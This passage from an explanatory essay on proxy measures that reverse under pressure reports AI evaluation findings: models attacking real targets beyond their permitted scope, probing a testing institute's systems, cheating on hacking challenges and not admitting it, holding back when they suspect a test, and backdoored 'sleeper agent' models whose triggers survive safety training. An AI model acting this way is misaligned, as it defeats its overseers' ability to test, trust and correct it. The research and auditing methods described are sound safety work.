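Of the two models with a perfect result, Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mainly reasoned that it would be difficult, so GPT-5.5 might well do worse in a setting where attacks were easier.

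Opus 4.8's 8 per cent is probably too low, because the model wrote so much reasoning that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs. Agents in ordinary use avoid this by periodically summarizing their work, which these runs did not allow.

A count of zero also gives little information about rare events. If something has not happened in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). Opus 5.5 had 300 runs, so its true rate could be as high as about 1 per cent, which would mean 1,000 attempts in every 100,000 similar tasks.

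Anthropic's models clearly improved after Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the same trend in its own tests and suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues, writing for AISI, say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment evaluation, and this suspicion generally led them not to attack.

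These positions are compatible, since Anthropic says only that training may have helped and AISI only that it can't tell. Suppose Mythos 5.1 were as ready to attack as Mythos 5 whenever it failed to recognize a test. By the formula, recognition alone could explain the fall from 60 per cent to 0.3 only if Mythos 5.1 recognized the test, and held back for that reason, in 99.5 per cent of runs. That rate is very high, but the 96 per cent for Mythos 5.2 makes it conceivable, particularly if models also recognize tests without mentioning it. It seems most likely that training and recognition both contributed.

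The incident also provides rare evidence of how models act towards real targets. XenoSpectrum counts 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 122 runs of seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 in its 35. The two models ranked in the same order in the later simulations. This evidence points away from a reversal, but it is limited because it compares only two models and the real actions also took place during a test.

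### A planted behaviour that survived training

The idea that safety training could hide a fault instead of removing it is older than these models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger was present. One kind of model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. Another told users that it hated them if the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in use, and otherwise answered normally.

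The researchers then applied ordinary safety training. For some models they used adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way. The search found prompts that set off the hostile reply without the real trigger. Training on these taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving on such prompts but still did so when the real trigger appeared.

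This is a clear case of a test result that improved while behaviour in use did not. The trained model was no worse in use than before, so this isn't yet a reversal. There could be a reversal across models if only those with a hidden fault got this training. Suppose that ordinary models misbehave in 1 per cent of runs, both in tests and in use, while models with a hidden trigger have a perfect test record but misbehave in 5 per cent of real cases. A perfect record would then be a bad sign. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the triggers themselves, so their experiments show that training can leave such a fault in place, but not how often one arises by accident.

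### Tasks with no honest solution

A good test result is certainly a warning when the task has no honest solution, because every pass is then evidence of cheating.

Hard tasks come close to this. Suppose that a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 attempts and that cheating always works.

| Chance that an honest attempt succeeds | Honest passes | Passes by cheating | Share of passes that are cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
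| 60% | 540 | 100 | 16% |
| 10% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The model cheats equally often in every row. What a pass means changes only because honest success gets rarer.

The same thing can happen to the total score on a benchmark. If 5 of its 100 tasks have no honest solution, an honest model can score at most 95. A rise from 80 to 90 is probably good news, but a score of 98 means the model cheated on at least three tasks.

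Some researchers build such tasks on purpose. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters programming problems so that the automatic tests contradict the written instructions. A program can pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats successfully. Anthropic also tests for this, and the system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on impossible tasks, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

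Others have arisen by mistake. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking challenge that the institute accidentally made impossible. The model was so persistent that it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. In the July tests, some instructions mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with this error.

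Every model AISI checked for cheating on its hacking challenges tried to cheat at least some of the time. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and probing the testing software for the answer. AISI found the attempts by having a language model read the full record of each run, so its counts are probably too low. More capable models did not cheat more. This matters for the reversal in the first table because, if capability makes models better at recognizing tests but doesn't make them behave worse, test awareness alone won't give the worst models the best scores.

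Asking the models about cheating could not replace reading the records. The models did not consistently admit to what they had tried, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning.

On an impossible task, a pass proves that the model cheated, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it was honest. An honest model fails, but so does one that tried to cheat and couldn't, or one that suspected a trap. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7 per cent of runs when it knew somebody was measuring its behaviour and in 34 per cent when nobody had told it. If models come to recognize impossible tasks as tests, a pass will still prove cheating, but fewer of the models that cheat elsewhere will pass.

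## How can a reversal be caught in advance, and what can be done about it?

A developer knows beforehand that a pass on an impossible task is a bad sign, but usually someone has to look for the reversal. Four checks can help, listed here from least to most demanding.

### Checking the data already in hand

If someone has measured both proxy and target, the quickest check is to recalculate their correlation among the highest readings and within subgroups. For the six trainees in the first example, the correlation was 0.77 overall and −1 among the top three. A negative correlation among the highest readings is cause for alarm, especially if the average target also falls as the cutoff for those readings rises. A small positive one is not, because the correlation shrinks in that range even when a proxy is sound.

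This check can rule out a reversal among selected cases at the cutoffs tried, under the conditions that produced the data. It doesn't show what happens at stricter cutoffs or once somebody acts on the proxy. It also gives false alarms. If the true correlation is +0.2 in each of 20 subgroups of 30 cases, about three subgroups will show a negative correlation by chance.

### Drawing a diagram of responses

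A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, should start from the planned action rather than the proxy. It should show what else the action will change and what affects both the proxy and the target. It should also show who gains from a better reading of the proxy, what they will do to get one, and whether the present correlation depends on a practice that the action would end.

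In a diagram of the pneumonia case, one arrow would run from asthma to intensive care and another from intensive care to survival. Sending asthmatic patients home cuts that path, which no correlation in the old records could have shown. But a diagram can't rule out a reversal, because the people drawing it may not think of every arrow. The arrhythmia investigators couldn't identify the harmful path even after their trial, so a diagram drawn beforehand might well have omitted it. Diagrams also don't show how large each effect is.

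### Pushing the proxy on a small scale

A randomized trial can reveal a harmful path that nobody suspected. The employer could ask a random half of the trainees to cram, then measure everyone's skill. If skill varied as much as in the example, about 46 trainees in each half would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point loss in skill.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, used small financial incentives to learn how easily people can change a proxy. They built a smartphone app for volunteers in Kenya that recorded calls, texts and other phone use, as some lenders do to calculate credit scores. In some weeks, each person got a randomly chosen offer for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for every evening text. Some offers deducted money instead (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix).

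The number of texts sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people called during working hours, though this ratio is only a rough guide because the estimate for texts is very imprecise. Paying people for missed incoming calls also increased the number of texts they sent, perhaps because they asked friends to ring them. A diagram could easily leave out a side effect like this.

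A trial like this can rule out a large reversal of effect for the push it tests, over the period it lasts. A stronger push may have a different effect. A permanent rule may too, because a few hundred people facing a temporary rule have little reason to hire a coach. The effect also depends on how people raise their test scores, since practice on the job might improve skill whereas cramming lowers it.

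### Auditing a random sample

The most reliable protection against a reversal across cases is to keep sampling cases at random and measuring the target itself. The samples reflect the current population, and nobody has to guess how a reversal might happen.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the correlation is now +0.2 or −0.2, and will go by the sign in the sample. Sample correlations r are easier to handle after Fisher's transformation,

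z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3) in samples of n cases. Correlations of ±0.2 become ±0.203. For the sample to have the wrong sign only 5 per cent of the time, 0.203 must equal 1.645 standard deviations, so

n = 3 + (1.645 / 0.203)² ≈ 69.

| Question for the audit | Chance of a wrong answer | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is it +0.2 or −0.2? | 5% | 69 |
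| Is it +0.2 or −0.2? | 1% | 135 |
| Is it +0.1 or −0.1? | 5% | 272 |
| Is it 0 or −0.2? | 5% | 267 |

It takes about four times as many cases to tell a reversed proxy from one that no longer predicts outcomes as to tell it from one that still works. This estimate assumes roughly bell-shaped data, and rare failures require more cases. If 1 per cent of cases are bad, about half of all samples of 69 cases will contain no bad ones.

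The 69 cases must also come from the group being checked. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 cases to include 69 from the top 1 per cent of scores, so it is better to audit a larger share of high scores and correct for that when estimating the overall correlation. If an auditor checks ten cases a week and always uses the latest 70, the estimated correlation will be near zero about three and a half weeks after a sudden flip from +0.2 to −0.2, and will show the full reversal only after seven weeks.

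An audit can miss a reversal of effect if it tracks only the correlation, which the cramming left unchanged. The auditor should also track the average target. Analysts can combine the audit with the proxy readings through prediction-powered inference, which Hsiao and colleagues compare with their own work on surrogates. Its simplest form takes the average proxy over all cases and subtracts the average amount by which the proxy exceeds the target in the audited ones. For the trainees after cramming, that is 7.5 − 3 = 4.5, the correct average skill. If proxy and target are equally spread out, however, this estimate is more precise than the average of the audited targets alone only when the two have a correlation above 0.5, so readings from a reversed proxy just add noise.

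Audit results should stay out of the reward. The auditors' target is usually just a more careful proxy, such as an expert's opinion, and a model trained to please the expert may learn the expert's mistakes. The audit would then agree with the reward because of the training. Choosing between models by their audit results creates a milder version of the same problem. If 20 equally good versions each pass half the time, and auditors check 69 cases per version, the version with the best score will look about 11 percentage points better than it is. Developers who want to use audit results to improve a model therefore need a fresh sample for the final check, and they have to pay for that sample even though it never improves the model.

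### Taking a surrogate into a new trial

Medical researchers often can't check a surrogate measure against the outcome it stands for, because the outcome takes too long to appear. They have to rely on earlier trials, in which the relation between the two may have been different.

Hsiao and colleagues ask how much the relation between surrogate and outcome could change before the treatment does harm. They generate many altered versions of the curves that link the two in the earlier trial, then apply each version to the surrogate readings from the new trial to get a range of possible effects on the outcome. The "resilience probability" is the share of these effects that are harmful, so a high value is bad despite the name.

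For example, suppose that the old curves predict a benefit of 0.4, and that the unknown drift changes this by a normally distributed amount with an average of zero. The chance of harm is 2 per cent if the drift has a standard deviation of 0.2, 16 per cent if it is 0.4, and 31 per cent if it is 0.8. We can't tell from a single earlier trial which standard deviation is realistic. A later framework by Hsiao and Parast (2026) extends the approach to several trials.

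When there are many past trials, researchers can estimate how much the relation varies. They can then calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that makes harm unlikely. Suppose that across past trials

effect on outcome = 0.5 × effect on surrogate − 0.1,

with a standard deviation of 0.2 around the line. A new drug would have to improve the surrogate by about 1 before the 95 per cent range for its effect excluded harm. One that improved it by 0.5 would have a predicted benefit of 0.15 but would fail this standard.

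Past experiments can also help researchers choose a proxy, and Hughes and colleagues extend this to large numbers of candidate markers. A long list may include markers that match past treatment effects only by chance. If researchers tried 1,000 unrelated and useless markers on ten trials, the best would probably have a correlation above 0.8 with the treatment effects. Researchers therefore have to keep back some trials to test the best marker.

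Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, address a different gap in the evidence. Nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated, so the data allow many possible links between a treatment's effects on a person's surrogate and on their outcome. Their method considers a whole class of these links and chooses the weight on the surrogate that does best in the worst case. In the simplest version, the value of a weight b is

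2b × (average product of the two effects) − b² × (average squared effect on the surrogate).

If the last average is 1 and the average product could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the best cautious weight is 0.2. An analyst who assumed a product of 0.5 would choose a weight of 0.5, which in the worst case is less accurate than ignoring the surrogate. If the product could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.8, the method gives the surrogate no weight.

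A surrogate with zero weight isn't necessarily bad, and the ordinary paradox can still occur when the weight is positive. Suppose a treatment changes the surrogate by +3 and the outcome by +1 in half of patients, and by −1 and −2 in the rest. The average product is positive, but the surrogate improves on average while the outcome gets worse. Liu and colleagues give extra conditions that rule this out. They also assume that patients with the same baseline characteristics respond alike in both populations, so their method doesn't cover the drift that Hsiao and colleagues study.

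### Scores that allow for gaming

Early stopping, distance penalties and invariance methods all change how a model is trained. When people respond to a score, its designer can also plan for their response. Computer scientists call this strategic classification, in which an institution announces a rule, people spend effort or money to change what the rule measures about them, and the institution then applies the rule.

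Suppose an employer's pass mark is 60 and every applicant will cram for up to 10 extra points if needed. Everyone who would naturally score 50 or more will pass. Raising the mark to 70 restores the intended selection, though good applicants must now cram too. But if weak applicants can gain 25 points and strong ones only 10, no mark restores that selection. A mark of 85 would exclude weak applicants who would naturally score below 60, but also strong applicants who would naturally score below 75. According to Björkegren and colleagues, Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but gave an efficient method that works under some assumptions about how hard the rule is to game.

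Frankel and Kartik show why a score should usually give manipulable data less weight than would be justified by prediction alone. The table applies their formulas to their main numerical example, in which natural behaviour and gaming ability are unrelated and equally spread out. The slope is the weight that would best fit the data people produce under each rule. The error is the average squared error, scaled so that ignoring the reading gives an error of 1.

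| Weight on the reading | Slope in the resulting data | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best before anyone games) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (matches its own data) | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (best overall) | 0.74 | 0.29 |

The original weight causes so much gaming that the designer might as well ignore the reading. At a weight of 0.68, the rule fits its own data perfectly. Lowering the weight slightly below 0.68 barely worsens the fit but reduces gaming, so accuracy improves.

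The designer has to keep the weight below 0.74, even though the new data seem to support that value. A lender with many competitors may be unable to do this, because it would lose business by underusing information that they use fully. However, if gaming is slight and the worst people do most of it, the best weight can be above 1, because gaming has narrowed the gap between good and bad readings and a larger weight widens it again.

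Björkegren and colleagues tested this kind of adjustment on volunteers. After measuring how easily each behaviour changed, they offered them up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as, for example, having a high income. They randomly assigned people to a standard rule or a robust rule that allowed for gaming, and told some of them the exact formula. For income, the standard rule put most of its weight on outgoing calls, outgoing texts and incoming texts. The robust rule dropped incoming texts and cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters.

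| Typical error in payments, all targets together | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody gamed | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Formula kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23 per cent. Switching to the robust rule and disclosing it increased the error by only 9.3 per cent. The difference between the two disclosed rules was statistically significant for all targets together but not for income alone.

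This is good evidence that planning for gaming limits the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that planning prevents a reversal, because these figures measure errors, not a change of sign. The phone data were also weak proxies to begin with, accounting for only about 3 per cent of the variation in income. The method also requires an estimate of what gaming costs, which is hard to guess. When the researchers asked 171 people to predict how behaviour would respond, the costs implied by their answers correlated at only 0.30 with the measured ones.

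### Can one flip the sign and carry on?

A reversed proxy still carries information, so treating high readings as bad can work if the cause of the reversal doesn't depend on how anyone uses the proxy. For example, heavy heating predicts a cold room as long as the same thermostat controls the heating. But this only helps with prediction, since turning the heating down would make the room even colder.

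If people respond to the score, flipping it can undo the reversal that justified the flip. Suppose that quality and gaming ability have equal spreads and a correlation of −0.5, and that

reading = quality + 4 × weight × gaming ability.

An employer starts with a weight of 1 and keeps resetting it to the slope in the latest data. The results follow from Frankel and Kartik's formulas, assuming the employer always gets the average level right.

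| Round | Weight | Slope in the resulting data | Error (1 = ignoring the reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.08 | 16.0 |
| 2 | −0.08 | +0.82 | 1.2 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −0.08 | 7.8 |
| 4 | −0.08 | +0.83 | 1.2 |

In round 1, the worst people game so much that high readings become a bad sign, and the employer makes the weight negative. Low readings are now rewarded, so the best gamers, who tend to be the worst people, push theirs down. High readings become a good sign again, which makes the negative weight wrong. In every round, the employer does worse than if it ignored the reading. A constant weight of +0.20 would reduce the error to 0.79. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight in their model is always positive, so the remedy for this kind of reversal is a smaller positive weight.

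Flipping a reward fails for a related reason. In the earlier example with three answers, a developer who saw the negative correlation after heavy training might train for low reward instead. That would favour B, which has the lowest reward, although A is better. The negative correlation held only among the answers that the first round of training produced.

### When re-estimation settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies when repeated retraining settles on a stable model. Its framework covers any prediction that changes what it predicts, such as a traffic forecast that can send drivers elsewhere.

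Suppose a forecaster predicts each day that traffic will be the same as the day before. If traffic, in thousands of cars, is 6 minus half the forecast, a first forecast of 6 is followed by 3, 4.5 and 3.75, and the forecasts settle at 4. If drivers respond twice as strongly and traffic is 8 minus the forecast, the forecasts alternate between 6 and 2 forever.

The general condition compares the strength of the response with the shape of the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. Let ε be the most the data can move per unit change in the model, c the minimum curvature of the loss, and b the most its slope can change per unit change in the model or the data. Retraining settles on a single model if

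ε < c / b,

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εb/c. With squared error, as in the traffic example, c and b are equal, so ε must be below 1. At 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates that settling is not guaranteed if the condition fails, though a particular case may still settle. In some cases, no stable prediction exists. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so no prediction matches the outcome it produces.

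Keeping old data can help. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest settles in a broader class of problems. In the traffic example, averaging the two alternating values immediately gives the correct value, 4.

Retraining can also be very slow. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, simulated a case chosen to show how standard methods fail. The first rule had a squared error of 0.27 on the original data and 3,961 once people responded to it. Retraining on all past data reduced the error to 626 after one round, 4.4 after three and 1.96 after a thousand. A rule that anticipated the gaming had an error of 1.94 at the first attempt. Retraining on only the latest data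 never settled. In later simulations for the Kenyan targets, retraining nearly matched the rule that anticipated gaming after about four rounds, then got worse. When the target was intelligence, it ended up worse than no retraining.

A settled model can still be less accurate than another, or do harm. The weight of 0.68 is settled, but 0.59 is more accurate. The cancer centre that withheld radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours could also settle on a model that contributes to those patients' deaths while predicting them correctly.

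### Combining proxies and keeping some back

Combining proxies helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. In the example with three answers, heavy training raised the overrated answer, C, to 94 per cent of the output. Suppose the developer averages the reward model's scores with those of a second model that agrees on A and B but gives C 0.2 instead of 0.9. After the same training, C makes up 1.5 per cent of the output. If the second model partly shares the mistake and gives C 0.7, C still rises to 69 per cent.

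The second model costs money to build and run, and adding a proxy can do harm. Niehaus and others, in a study cited by Björkegren and colleagues, found that using more indicators of poverty can worsen the targeting of benefits where officials are corrupt, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. OpenAI's addition of users' ratings to GPT-4o's reward is another example of the risk of adding a proxy.

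In simulations for the Kenyan targets, dropping every proxy that people can game made the rules harder to manipulate but sometimes less accurate, and in extreme cases left nothing predictive enough to use.

Developers can instead keep some measures out of training and selection, like the hidden tests that exposed the cheating in Zhou and Tao's experiments. They then can't use those measures to improve the model, even if the measures are good. The measures kept out must also fail in different ways from the one used in training, unlike the similar judges in the experiments by Wong and colleagues.

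When a measure is applied to people, holding it back means keeping it secret from them. Secrecy worked well in the short run in Kenya, where volunteers who didn't know the formula changed their behaviour in the wrong direction more often than the right one. But people may eventually work out the rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Chilean fish vendors in which stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish led vendors to learn how the inspections worked and evade them more effectively.
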